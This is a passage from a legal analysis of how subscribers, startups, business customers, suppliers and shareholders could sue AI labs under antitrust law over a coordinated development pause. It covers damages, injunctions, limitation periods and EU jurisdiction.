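Subscribers can get more help from *Olean v. Bumble Bee* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit allowed buyers of canned tuna to sue as a class over price fixing. The buyers' expert estimated an average overcharge of about 10% and found that 94.5% of the direct purchasers had paid too much at least once. The companies' expert estimated that up to 28% were unharmed. The court held that the judge could certify the class without settling this dispute, as long as the buyers' evidence could prove harm to the whole class if a jury believed it.

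AI subscribers want different things from a new model, whereas the tuna buyers all wanted cheaper tuna. A programmer who works with Claude all day might gain hundreds of dollars a month from a better model, while someone who asks for recipes might not notice the change. An expert could avoid these differences by arguing that competition would have forced the labs to cut the price of their old models. Since customers on the same plan generally pay the same price, they would all have lost the same amount. But the expert would need evidence that labs respond to better rivals by charging less, since labs might instead keep the price and improve the product.

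It is also unclear how many unharmed people a class may include. The Supreme Court agreed to decide this in *Labcorp v. Davis* but dismissed the case in June 2025 without deciding the question.

A class that seeks only an injunction avoids much of this. Its members must show that the defendants' conduct affects them all in a way that one order could remedy, and a pause fits that description well. So labs could avoid paying damages to millions of customers and still face a court order to end the pause.

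### Bryant v. Microsoft

Eleven other ChatGPT subscribers had already made a similar claim in October 2025, when they sued Microsoft over its contract to supply OpenAI with computing power. Their complaint, *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), alleged that OpenAI had agreed early in its history to use only Microsoft's cloud service, and that Microsoft, which sells its own AI assistant, used this exclusivity to keep its competitor short of computing power. As a result, they claimed, ChatGPT became slower, worse and too expensive, and OpenAI held back features.

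The subscribers cited what they called a natural experiment. In June 2025 Microsoft relaxed the restriction and let OpenAI buy computing power from Google. The subscribers claimed that OpenAI immediately cut the price of its tokens by 80% and released better models, along with image features that had been delayed. Tokens are the units of text by which developers pay for access to a model. The proposed class covered people and businesses in the US that bought ChatGPT subscriptions between 30 November 2022 and 10 June 2025, according to *Antitrust Lawsuit Claims Microsoft Has Artificially Inflated ChatGPT Prices*.

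In September 2026 a federal judge in California refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Other claims apparently survived.

| | *Bryant* | September 2026 class action |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Microsoft, which did not sell the subscriptions | The four companies that sell them |
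| Alleged restraint | An exclusive contract to supply computing power | An agreement among rivals to slow development |
| Evidence of an agreement | A contract | Public statements and reported talks |
| Claimed harm | Inflated prices, poor quality and delayed features | Less valuable subscriptions |
| Basis for comparison | Prices and features after June 2025 | None so far |
| Arbitration | Judge refused to order it | SpaceXAI has invoked it |
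| Antitrust claim | Dismissed | No ruling reported |

The dismissal does not bind the judge in the September case, and how much it matters depends on why the earlier judge dismissed the claim. That judge may have objected that the subscribers had bought from OpenAI but were suing Microsoft, or that the claim was too old, since Microsoft and OpenAI made their deal in 2019 and federal law generally allows four years to sue. The September claimants have neither problem. An exclusive supply contract also has ordinary business reasons, particularly when the supplier has invested billions in its customer, so a court would judge it under the rule of reason. The September claimants can at least argue for the per se rule.

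The labs would benefit most if the judge doubted that the subscribers had suffered an antitrust injury. The 80% cut applied to tokens, which subscribers don't buy. According to the complaint itself, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost about $20 a month both in 2023 and in October 2025, four months after Microsoft had relaxed the restriction. The subscribers therefore had to base their claim largely on quality, and a judge could ask how much of ChatGPT's improvement came from the extra computing power. OpenAI was also under pressure from DeepSeek, a cheap Chinese competitor, and might have improved ChatGPT anyway.

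That objection would be stronger against the September case, whose claimants cannot yet point to any change in price or quality. A real pause might give them such evidence. If several labs resumed work on the same day and soon released much better models at the old prices, customers could compare what they got for the same money before and after work resumed.

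## Suits by startups, business customers and suppliers

Companies can also sue over a joint pause, although some would gain from it, such as rivals that keep working and may win customers from the paused labs. A startup may lose its business if the labs persuade suppliers not to sell to it. Companies that build products on a lab's models have to wait for better models, and companies that sell chips or data-centre space may get fewer orders. Each company must meet the same tests of antitrust injury and standing as the subscribers, so its chances depend mostly on how the pause hurts it.

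### Rivals that would gain

Mark Zuckerberg did not join the calls for a slowdown. If the four defendants in the September case stopped releasing models for six months, Meta could sell its models to customers who wanted something newer. Meta would then have little reason to sue, and under three Supreme Court decisions it probably would not have the right to.

In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), American television makers accused Japanese rivals of a long conspiracy to drive them out of the market. They pointed to agreements among the Japanese companies that set minimum export prices and limited how many American distributors each company could use. The Supreme Court held that the American makers could not recover damages for those agreements, even if they were unlawful. It wrote that restraints that limit output "actually benefit competitors by making supercompetitive pricing more attractive".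 By the same reasoning, a lab outside a pause could not recover damages from the labs that agreed to limit their output.

Meta, as an outsider, might still lose customers if the paused labs spent the six months making their existing models cheaper and more reliable. In *Cargill v. Monfort* (1986), a beef packer sued to stop two larger rivals from merging because it feared they would pay more for cattle and charge less for beef. In *Atlantic Richfield*, an independent petrol retailer complained that ARCO had agreed with its dealers to keep prices too low. The Court rejected both claims because a company that loses sales to lower prices has been harmed by competition, at least if those prices stay above cost.

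### Startups that the labs shut out

Smaller companies worry more about exclusion. PYMNTS reported that some have questioned whether an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, and the FTC's Ferguson shares their concern about barriers to entry. Clubic reported that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel. This worry has some basis in how a pause would be designed, because labs that stop work will want to be sure that no newcomer overtakes them. Their safety and sales staff will therefore both want the limits to apply to everyone.

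A startup can have a claim if the labs act together to keep it out of the market. The classic example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples* (1961). A small Illinois company twice asked the American Gas Association to approve its ceramic gas burner, and the association refused, although the company claimed that its burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones. The company alleged that its competitors influenced the tests and that gas utilities in the association would not supply gas for unapproved burners. The lower courts dismissed the case, reasoning that the public could easily do without one burner maker. The Supreme Court revived it because customers would not buy even a good burner if they could not get gas for it.

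If labs and cloud companies agreed to rent large clusters of chips only to developers with a safety certificate, a startup without a certificate could make much the same complaint, because an AI developer needs computing power as much as a burner needs gas.

Lawyers call a joint refusal to deal a group boycott. Courts once condemned most boycotts under the per se rule, but the Supreme Court narrowed this in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court held that the expelled retailer could not rely on the per se rule unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something retailers needed to compete. Under *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), a per se boycott also requires an agreement among competitors, so courts would apply the rule of reason to a deal between one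 lab and one cloud company.

The labs could also exclude a startup through the standard itself. In *Allied Tube*, the steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit, which lost 394 to 390. The plastic maker won $3.8 million in damages, before trebling, for sales it lost because buyers followed the private code. The Court accepted that safety standards can benefit buyers, but only if the association bases them on objective expert judgment and stops members with a commercial interest from biasing the process.

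A standards body can be liable too. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a volunteer on an engineering society's boiler committee worked for the leading maker of a safety device. He helped arrange an official letter implying that a new competitor's device was unsafe, and his company's salesmen showed it to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although the society had not approved the letter and gained nothing from it. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google staff their planned standards body with their own engineers, it will run the same risk whenever it fails a startup's model.

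A standard can exclude startups even if nobody rigs the test. Few startups could afford an evaluation contract like Anthropic's with Accenture. The labs could reduce this risk by charging small developers less, or by requiring evaluators only above a high level of computing power.

Many startups also depend on access to the large labs' models. A lab can generally decide on its own to cut a startup off, because *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) leaves most companies free to choose whom they deal with. But the startup has a boycott claim if several labs agree to cut it off, for instance because it refused to join their pause. If it joined under pressure, it could probably still sue. In *Perma Life Mufflers v. International Parts* (1968), the Supreme Court let dealers challenge restrictive agreements they had signed.

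### A startup refused computing power

An imaginary startup has 60 employees, $150 million from investors and a written offer from a large cloud company to rent it 10,000 chips for a training run. Four labs then announce a pause and a safety standard, and the three largest cloud companies sign an agreement with them not to rent clusters of that size to uncertified developers. Certification requires resident evaluators at $40 million a year, which the startup can't afford. The cloud company withdraws its offer. Five months later the startup finds a smaller provider, which charges $6 million more.

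The startup should have no difficulty showing antitrust injury if it claims that the labs stopped it from competing for the customers who were waiting for a better model. It can't base its claim on the labs' own pause, because it gained from that as their competitor.

The startup also has a strong argument for standing, because the refusal harmed it directly and nobody has a better claim to sue over it. Its investors lost money only because the startup did. Since the startup has not yet sold a model, the labs may argue that it would never have entered the market. In *Bubar v. Ampco Foods* (1985), the Ninth Circuit asked would-be competitors for evidence of experience, financing and concrete steps such as contracts. The written offer would therefore help the startup more as evidence than any forecast in its business plan.

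The agreement is easy to prove here because the cloud companies signed it. Proof would be much harder if each company had read the published standard and decided for itself to require a certificate. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a maker of rods for oil pumps lost its case over a delayed certification because the institute had not obliged anyone to avoid uncertified rods.

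The startup would next argue that the per se rule applies because the three cloud companies control most large clusters. The labs would answer that the startup found another provider, so it did not need those three. If the judge chose the rule of reason, the labs could present their safety evidence. A court would probably be more receptive to that evidence in defence of a standard than of the pause itself, because a standard gives buyers information about the product, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Allied Tube*. The startup's best reply would be that a cheaper test would have given the same protection, or that the labs had not passed the test themselves.

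The extra $6 million is easy to prove, and trebling makes it $18 million. The profits from launching five months earlier might be far larger, but the startup would need evidence that customers would have bought the model. It has a better case than any of the September subscribers because it can show a judge the contract that excluded it, a bill and the offer it lost.

### X Corp. against the advertisers

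In August 2024, Elon Musk's social network X brought a boycott claim against another association concerned with safety, the World Federation of Advertisers. The federation ran GARM, a programme behind the brand-safety standards in the FTC's case against the advertising agencies. X alleged that the federation and companies such as Mars and CVS had jointly withheld billions of dollars in advertising after Musk bought the platform.

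Judge Jane Boyle of the federal court in northern Texas dismissed the case on 26 March 2026 because X had not shown antitrust injury. She found no allegation that the boycott was meant to help "a competing social media company to corner the supply market", according to Mekelburg's *Elon Musk's X loses case alleging advertiser boycott of its platform*. Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content*, a commentary hostile to X, reproduces her further reasoning that GARM was the advertisers' own organisation, so even if it had stood between X and its customers, the customers themselves were "deciding not to deal". She did not let X file a new complaint.

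X appealed, and the Justice Department supported its argument that Boyle had misapplied the injury test (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Backs X Corp.'s 5th Circ. Advertiser Boycott Appeal*). The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine*, which summarises a brief for neither side, makes a similar criticism. It argues that a judge should assume the boycott was unlawful and ask whether X's loss came from the reduction in competition, and should treat whether the boycott really harmed competition as a separate question. On that approach, X did allege an injury, namely sales lost because of a group of powerful buyers.

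The law professor John Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, adds that the victim of a boycott need not show that one of its own competitors took part. He cites *Professional Engineers*, the dentists' case and the lawyers' boycott, in which the harm fell on the members' trading partners. The government brought all three cases and did not have to prove antitrust injury, so they give his argument less support than they appear to. Perlman (2026), in *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*, reported on 4 November that the advertisers maintain X simply lost customers to its competitors.

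The hypothetical startup could probably meet Boyle's test, since the labs behind the standard compete with it and would benefit from its absence. Her ruling would matter more if customers organised the boycott. If a group of banks agreed to buy models only from developers that had joined the pause, a developer that had not joined would be in roughly X's position, and could sue in Texas only if the appeals court disagreed with Boyle.

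The federation won in court, but X still got most of what it wanted. GARM closed within days of the lawsuit. When the federation settled with X in July 2026, it promised not to revive GARM or create a similar programme, according to CNA's *X, World Federation of Advertisers settle litigation over GARM dispute*. TechSpot's *X settles with advertising group after accusing it of coordinating a boycott* (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the appeal continues against the other defendants. A small AI standards body might also close rather than pay for years of litigation, even if its lawyers expected to win.

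Musk's SpaceX now owns X, so it is arguing for a lenient test of antitrust injury in the X case while defending itself against the subscribers in California. The subscribers' lawyers will presumably quote X's briefs.

### Companies that build on a lab's models

Many companies build products on a lab's models, pay the lab by the token and sell the products to their own customers. These companies are direct purchasers, like subscribers who pay on a lab's website, but they can lose much more and prove their losses more easily.

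Suppose a company sells contract-review software to law firms. One firm has agreed to buy it once it passes an accuracy test. The software fails with the lab's current model but passes with an unreleased one that the lab has let the company try. The lab then joins a pause that delays the release by six months, and the firm cancels. The company can show what the new model could do, when it expected the release and what the delay cost. If the order would have earned it $1.5 million in profit, it could recover $4.5 million after trebling.

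The Second Circuit's decision in *DirecTV, LLC v. Nexstar Media Group, Inc.* (2025) supports such claims. DirecTV buys the right to show local television stations. It alleged that Nexstar and two smaller broadcasters had fixed their fees, and it refused to pay. In October 2022, the two smaller companies withdrew their stations from nearly one million DirecTV subscribers, thousands of whom cancelled. The trial judge dismissed the case because DirecTV had never paid the inflated fees. The appeals court reversed the dismissal by two votes to one and held that "lost profits from a reduction in output represent a cognizable antitrust injury".

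Like DirecTV, a company waiting for a delayed model has lost profits because its supplier withheld something. The comparison is imperfect, because the broadcasters withheld stations that already existed, and the Second Circuit relied partly on DirecTV's long history of agreements with them. A company that had tried the new model would be in a fairly similar position to DirecTV. A company that only hoped for something better would have the same difficulty as the subscribers. The Second Circuit's decision doesn't bind the California court, but *Glen Holly* does, and it also concerned a business customer that lost access to a product.

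The company might instead claim that competition would have forced the labs to charge less for tokens. Under *Hanover Shoe v. United Shoe Machinery* (1968), it could recover the whole overcharge, even if it had raised its prices to cover it. Its customers, as indirect purchasers, generally could not recover under federal law.

Whether a company can claim federal damages for an overcharge can depend on how it buys its tokens. Many businesses use Claude through Amazon's cloud or OpenAI's models through Microsoft's. If a judge treats the cloud company as the buyer, only the cloud company can claim those damages. Amazon and Microsoft are unlikely to sue, because Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI.

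Business customers have other reasons to hesitate. Their contracts often exclude damages for lost profits, although courts are reluctant to enforce a clause that waives antitrust claims in advance. Customers may also depend on the lab they would sue. The most likely claimant is a company that has already moved to another supplier or gone out of business.

### Chip makers and data-centre owners

Suppliers might lose more money than anyone else, since the labs spend so much on chips and data centres, but most could not recover it. The U.S. Code gives treble damages to anyone injured "by reason of" an antitrust violation, and courts read these words to exclude remote losses. In *Eagle v. Star-Kist Foods* (1987), the Ninth Circuit rejected claims by tuna crews whose pay depended on the price that canneries paid for the catch. The boat owners, who sold the fish, could bring their own suits.

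This rule can be strict. A company that supplied family doctors in Tennessee with staff and materials for allergy tests alleged that the dominant allergy practice, with 70% of the market, had persuaded insurers to stop paying those doctors. In October 2025, a Sixth Circuit panel held that the supplier could not sue. According to LexBlog's *Sixth Circuit Requires Proximate Causation for Indirect Seller Antitrust Claims* (2025), the judges decided that the supplier's harm was too indirect even if it was an antitrust injury.

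The full Sixth Circuit refused to rehear *Academy of Allergy & Asthma in Primary Care v. Amerigroup Tennessee, Inc.* (2026). Judge John Bush accepted that the panel had reasonably applied precedent but worried about new competitors that can enter a market only by working with a partner. He noted that the Second and Seventh Circuits allow indirect sellers to sue when a boycott denies them access to a market. The supplier, United Biologics (2026), has asked the Supreme Court to take the case and calls the decision "egregiously wrong".

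Even the more generous rule would not help most suppliers in a pause case. A chip maker whose orders fall because labs are training less has not suffered a boycott. Chip sales may not fall at all, because a lab that stops training can use its chips to serve customers, and other buyers may take the chips it doesn't need.

An agreement to train less affects chip makers only indirectly, but an agreement to cap each lab's chip purchases would restrain the chip market itself. In *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948), the Supreme Court let beet growers sue refiners that had agreed on what to pay them. A chip maker could rely on that case, though it might not want to sue its best customers. Labs that want to limit computing power can lower the risk of such a suit by capping the size of training runs instead of purchases.

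### Shareholders

A lab's shareholders could claim that its directors harmed the company by pausing. Holland & Knight mention this risk under fiduciary duties. Shareholders wouldn't have to prove antitrust injury, because the claim falls under company law. They would probably still lose, because courts in Delaware, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent Alphabet are incorporated, rarely second-guess a business decision that informed directors made in good faith. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, and only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue over how they do so. Directors have much less protection if they knew that the pause was illegal, because Delaware law does not let them break the law on purpose, even for the company's benefit. Shareholders could then try to make them repay the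 resulting fines and damages, so directors should get written antitrust advice before they approve a pause. Shareholders who bought shares while the company was hiding a pause from investors could also sue for securities fraud. Announcing the pause openly would largely prevent such claims.

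## What a court can award: damages and injunctions for delayed models

A private claimant who proves that labs unlawfully agreed to pause still has to quantify the resulting loss. In most cartel cases the loss is an overcharge, the difference between what customers paid and what they would have paid under competition. The September subscribers paid the same price as before, so their complaint claims a "quality-adjusted overcharge" (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They argue that the companies base their subscription prices on access to their best models and steady improvements, so a customer who gets fewer improvements for the same $20 has paid too much.

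The subscribers concede in their complaint that the alleged agreement has not affected any product now on sale, so they probably have no provable damages yet.

### The fact of a loss and its size

Courts demand firm proof that a claimant lost something, but accept a rough estimate of how much. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Story Parchment Company v. Paterson Parchment Paper Company* (1931). Three established makers of parchment paper had conspired against a newcomer and cut their prices, eventually below cost. A jury awarded the newcomer $65,000, but an appeals court thought nobody could know what prices would have been without the conspiracy. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that a claimant can't recover for a loss the violation may not have caused, but that if the violation clearly caused a loss, the jury may estimate the amount, "although the result be only approximate".

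The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures, Inc.* (1946) applied this rule to a delay. Distributors and rival cinemas had conspired to favour their own theatres, so the Jackson Park Theatre in Chicago could not get films until ten weeks after the downtown cinemas had finished with them. Jackson Park's owners measured their loss in two ways. A comparable rival that got films a week earlier had earned about $116,000 more over five years. Jackson Park's receipts had also fallen by about $126,000 since the years when it could still get some films that no other cinema had shown.

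The jury awarded $120,000, which the trial judge trebled. The Supreme Court upheld the award and held that a wrongdoer must bear the uncertainty his own wrong created. It also held that a jury may not rely on "speculation or guesswork", even if the wrongdoer has made it impossible to calculate the damages exactly.

Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented in *Bigelow* because he saw no proof that the distributors would have treated Jackson Park any better if each had acted alone. The labs would certainly raise the same point, arguing that they would have delayed their models anyway. The majority in *Bigelow* was not persuaded, and in *Story Parchment* the Court refused to assume that the conspirators would have cut prices independently. But a defendant can still try to prove that it would have acted the same way on its own.

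### Delayed generic drugs

Much of the modern law on delayed products comes from cases about generic drugs. Typically, a brand-name drug maker sues a generic manufacturer for patent infringement, then pays it to settle and delay its launch. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court held that such payments can violate antitrust law. Pharmacies, wholesalers and insurers have since sued for what they overpaid while they waited for the cheaper drug.

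Drug buyers' losses from a delayed generic are fairly easy to calculate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pharmacy chain buys 100,000 pills a month at $5 each and that the generic would have cost $2. A six-month delay costs the chain $1.8 million, or $5.4 million after trebling. The generic contains the same active ingredient, so nobody has to put a value on differences in quality. Economists can estimate its price from similar drugs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found in 2019 that a single generic sold for 39% less than the brand had cost, and that prices fell by more than 95% with six or more competitors. In 2015 Teva agreed to pay $512 million over claims of this kind by direct purchasers of Provigil, a drug for sleep disorders.

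Buyers can still lose if they fail to prove that the agreement caused the delay. AstraZeneca, which made the heartburn drug Nexium, settled a patent suit with the generic manufacturer Ranbaxy, which agreed not to launch its generic version until a set date. According to Justia's summary, *In re Nexium Antitrust Litigation* (2016), the jury found an antitrust violation but no injury that entitled the buyers to damages. It was not persuaded that AstraZeneca would have allowed an earlier launch without the unlawful payment. The trial judge also refused a permanent injunction and a new trial, and the First Circuit upheld the result in *In re Nexium Antitrust* (2016).

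The antitrust claims brought by buyers of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL did not reach a jury. The generic might have arrived sooner if its maker had obtained a licence to another company's patent or won in court, but the Third Circuit found too little evidence for either in *In re Wellbutrin XL Antitrust* (2017). The trial judge had also excluded the buyers' economic expert, according to Justia's *In re Wellbutrin XL Antitrust Litigation* (2017).

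Bloomberg Law's *Principles Of Antitrust Causation Are Alive And Well[Butrin]* (2018), which defends the *Wellbutrin* decision, states the test as whether a lawful generic would more likely than not have entered the market earlier without the settlement. The Third Circuit later revived a suit over vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, because the trial judge had declined to do the *Wellbutrin* analysis.

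Critics of *Wellbutrin* answer that the payment itself was evidence that the patent was weak, because a company confident of its patent would hardly pay a competitor a large sum to stay away. Subscribers could similarly argue that a lab's agreement to pause is evidence that it would otherwise have continued, because a lab that would have stopped anyway had little need of its rivals' promises.

### Reconstructing a model that nobody released

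A claimant in a pause case would have to build the same comparison for a product that may never have existed, starting with its release date. For a generic drug, the FDA's records often show when it could have gone on sale. For a model, the best evidence would be the lab's launch calendar, its bookings of computing power and its planned date for finishing safety tests. These dates slip for ordinary reasons, so an expert would probably compare planned and actual dates for the lab's earlier models. If those had come out two months late on average, a judge might expect the expert to allow for that.

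The claimant also has to show when the restraint began to have an effect. Levine reports that the September complaint alleges that a working group of company representatives has met regularly since July. If the subscribers prove this, they could look for launch dates that changed before Amodei's essay.

Price is easier to estimate, at least for consumers, because the lab's existing plans are a reasonable guide to what it would have charged for the delayed model. This is harder for a business that pays by the token, because labs can price each new model separately.

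The value of the missing improvement is the hardest figure to estimate. One approach, following *Bigelow*, is to compare the paused labs with a lab outside the pause. If Meta released a better model at the same price while four other labs waited, an expert could estimate what those labs' customers were missing. But Meta might have improved faster or slower than the paused labs would have, and it would have faced less competition during the pause.

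An expert could also wait for the pause to end and look at what customers did when the delayed model arrived. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this type of comparison, using the claimant's own past profits, in *Eastman Kodak v. Southern Photo* (1927). A third method is a survey that asks people to choose between imaginary plans with different models and prices. Such surveys show the most customers would pay for a better model, which can be well above the price they would have paid in a competitive market.

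None of these methods works well if the labs stopped before training the model. A finished model held back for six months has test scores, and perhaps business customers who tried it. For a model that was never trained, an expert could only extrapolate from earlier models. A judge can exclude expert evidence as unreliable before a jury hears it, and the defendants would probably ask for that here.

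Finally, the claimant must show how much of the delay the agreement caused. OpenAI has twice stopped training for safety reasons, which supports the defence that it would have paused without the agreement, similar to the defence that succeeded in *Nexium*. But the Anthropic Institute and the employees who signed the July statement both stressed the competitive disadvantage of slowing down alone. A lab will struggle to convince a jury that it would have stopped without the agreement if it has publicly said that it could not stop alone.

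Microsoft has already argued that such losses are too uncertain. In *Bryant*, it urged the judge to dismiss the ChatGPT subscribers' case, arguing that their injury was indirect and speculative, according to Amy Miller's *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed* (2026). It is unclear whether that argument led to the later dismissal of the antitrust claim.

### An invented example

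Suppose four labs together have 10 million American subscribers who each pay $20 a month. The labs jointly delay their next models by six months, and the missing improvement would have been worth 10% of the price. The subscribers paid $1.2 billion during the delay, so they lost $120 million in value. Trebling raises the damages to $360 million. Each subscriber lost $12 and would receive $36 before legal costs.

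The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Loss | After trebling |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $120 million | $360 million |
| 20 million subscribers | $240 million | $720 million |
| Only a quarter of subscribers would have had the new models on their plans | $30 million | $90 million |
| The agreement caused two of the six months | $40 million | $120 million |
| Every lab would have waited six months anyway | None | None |
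| The improvement was worth 1% of the price | $12 million | $36 million |
| The improvement was worth 25% of the price | $300 million | $900 million |

If the agreement caused any delay at all, the size of the award depends largely on the value of the improvement. The calculation is a simple multiplication, so the figure with the widest range of reasonable estimates affects the total most. The two sides would hardly dispute the number of subscribers or the price, which the labs' billing records show. But they could easily disagree about whether a better model was worth 1% or 25% of the price, and the award is 25 times larger at the higher figure.

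Subscribers are only some of the labs' customers. If businesses had spent $3 billion on the models during the same six months and also lost 10%, they could claim another $900 million after trebling.

### One lab can owe the whole award

Because the labs would be jointly and severally liable, a claimant who wins $360 million can collect all of it from one of them, even if that lab had only a tenth of the sales. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), a concrete supplier accused of price fixing wanted its alleged co-conspirators to share any damages. The Supreme Court held that antitrust defendants have no right to this sharing, known as contribution, and left it to Congress to create one.

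Settlements can add to the burden on a defendant that loses at trial. The judge trebles the loss first and then deducts what the other defendants paid to settle, an order the Ninth Circuit adopted in *Flintkote v. Lysfjord* (1957). Suppose that three of the four labs in the example settle for a total of $45 million and the fourth loses at trial. The fourth owes $360 million less $45 million, or $315 million. That is roughly 26 times the $12 million or so of the loss that it caused with its tenth of the sales. If the judge deducted the settlements before trebling, it would owe $225 million.

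Claimants' lawyers use this arithmetic to get settlements. They can offer the first lab a low settlement because they can still collect the rest from the others. Each later settlement leaves fewer labs to pay any remaining damages, so the last one may settle even if it has a good defence. SpaceXAI could be that last lab, although the public evidence against it is the weakest.

Defendants can partly protect themselves by agreeing at the start of a case to split any judgment according to their sales. Congress has also limited damages against successful leniency applicants and certain joint ventures that notify the government in advance.

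### Legal costs

A claimant who wins damages recovers reasonable lawyers' fees from the defendants on top of the trebled award, but a defendant who wins has to pay its own fees. Judges can add interest on the actual loss from the day the claimant served the complaint, but seldom do.

Legal fees can matter more than the damages. In 1986 a jury found that the National Football League had unlawfully monopolised professional football, but awarded a rival league only one dollar. That was trebled to three dollars, and the rival also received about $5.5 million for its lawyers. The labs could owe a similar amount if subscribers proved that a pause was unlawful and caused them a tiny loss. Subscribers who proved no loss, like the buyers of Nexium, would get neither damages nor fees.

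### How long claimants have

A private claimant has four years to seek damages under federal antitrust law, normally starting when the violation injures her, which may be long after the labs sign the agreement. In *Zenith Radio v. Hazeltine* (1971), the Supreme Court held that if a future loss is too speculative to claim, the period for that loss begins only when the claimant suffers it. A subscriber therefore loses little by waiting until a model is late.

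Under *Klehr v. A. O. Smith* (1997), each sale at a cartel's price can start a new four-year limitations period, but only for the loss on that sale. If judges treat monthly renewals the same way, a subscriber who paid from January to June 2027 and sued in April 2031 could claim for the later payments but not the first three. A secret pause could expose the labs for longer, because the period generally doesn't run while defendants fraudulently conceal a conspiracy, but publishing the terms prevents that extension.

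If the Justice Department sues over a pause, the time limit for private and state claims on the same subject also stops running until the case ends and for one more year. A customer injured by a delay in March 2027 would normally have until March 2031 to sue. If the Department sues in January 2029 and its case ends in June 2032, she has until June 2033. An investigation or a demand for documents does not stop the period. The Supreme Court held in *Minnesota Mining v. New Jersey Wood Finishing* (1965) that an FTC case can also suspend it, but the decision concerned the Clayton Act, and it is less certain that a complaint based only on Section 5 would do the same.

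The other is a proposed class action, which pauses the filing deadline for everyone in the proposed class under *American Pipe v. Utah* (1974). If the judge in the September case refused to certify a class in 2029, subscribers could still sue individually. But under *China Agritech v. Resh* (2018), they couldn't use the extra time to start another class action. Since few people would sue alone over $12, *China Agritech* protects the labs from most of these claims.

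### After a government victory

A final judgment that the Justice Department wins under the antitrust laws, civil or criminal, is prima facie evidence against the same defendants in later private suits, meaning the jury may rely on it unless the defendants rebut it. Private claimants usually want to go further and bar the defendants from disputing the same facts again. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), if the defendant had a full and fair chance to defend itself the first time. A criminal conviction after trial would be especially useful to claimants because prosecutors must meet a higher standard of proof.

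FTC findings are less useful to private claimants, because the Clayton Act does not let them bind a defendant in a private antitrust case. Early consent decrees, like the carmakers' in 1969, do not help private claimants either, so a lab that expects private suits has good reason to settle early with the government. If the Justice Department loses, private claimants can still sue, since they were not parties to the first case.

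If the government won a judgment against the labs, subscribers would not have to prove that the labs agreed, which is the hardest part of the September case. Subscribers would still have to prove their own injury and its amount.

### Injunctions

The September subscribers also want an injunction under Section 16 of the Clayton Act, for which a threatened injury is enough. Levine reports that they argue the agreement has already changed how the companies invest and plan releases, and that its continuation is itself the injury. They would not have to calculate damages, but they would still have to link the threatened loss to the agreement. In *Nexium*, the trial judge denied the buyers relief because they had not proved causation, as Wolters Kluwer's *Judgment for Drug Companies Unlikely the End of the Road* explains.

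A court could forbid the labs from agreeing on release dates, training limits or capability thresholds. It could also cancel any penalties for leaving the pause and prohibit the labs from exchanging unpublished training plans. But each lab could still decide on its own to withhold its model, which the subscribers accept. They object when rivals, in words quoted by CBS News, "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

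An order of this kind could leave every model unreleased. Each lab would know that the others had stopped, so it might keep waiting for a while. How long depends on whether the labs were right that it was too risky to slow down alone. If they were, ending the agreement should be enough to restart development, because each lab would fear that another had quietly resumed training. If the labs kept waiting for months, that would be some evidence that the agreement had never mattered much.

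Time is a bigger problem for claimants, since a six-month pause would end before trial. They would need a preliminary injunction, which a judge can grant within weeks. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), they must show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the injunction is in the public interest.

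Courts don't usually regard a loss as irreparable if money can make up for it. Subscribers can therefore argue that they need an injunction because nobody can calculate what a missing model is worth, even though the same problem weakens their claim for damages. They must still show that a real loss is likely.

The public interest might also give the labs their best chance to present evidence about catastrophic risk. *Winter* concerned naval sonar that could injure whales, and the Supreme Court let the exercises continue because the Navy's need to train outweighed the harm. A lab could argue that a judge should be at least as reluctant to end a pause if a model had just failed a test for dangerous capabilities. The subscribers would cite *Professional Engineers* in response. A judge who accepted that argument at trial might still hesitate to order an immediate end to the pause on a few weeks'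 evidence.

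## Enforcement in the EU and the UK

Labs that pause together would also have to satisfy competition authorities in Europe, where they sell the same models. The European Commission enforces EU competition law, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces a nearly identical British statute. In 2021 the Commission fined carmakers for an agreement that only limited technical development, which gives it a precedent that American enforcers lack. The American smog case of 1969 ended in a settlement without a fine.

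### When European law reaches a pause agreed in California

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU covers agreements that companies make abroad but carry out in the EU. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), producers from North America and Scandinavia had coordinated the prices they charged European customers. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that it didn't matter where they had agreed, because they had used those prices in Europe.

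This test is harder to apply to a pause, which the labs would carry out by not selling something. *Intel v Commission* (2017) largely resolves this problem. Intel had paid the Chinese computer maker Lenovo to postpone laptops that used a competitor's chips. The Court held that EU law also applies if conduct abroad will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. A delay to the next version of ChatGPT or Claude would very probably have such an effect.

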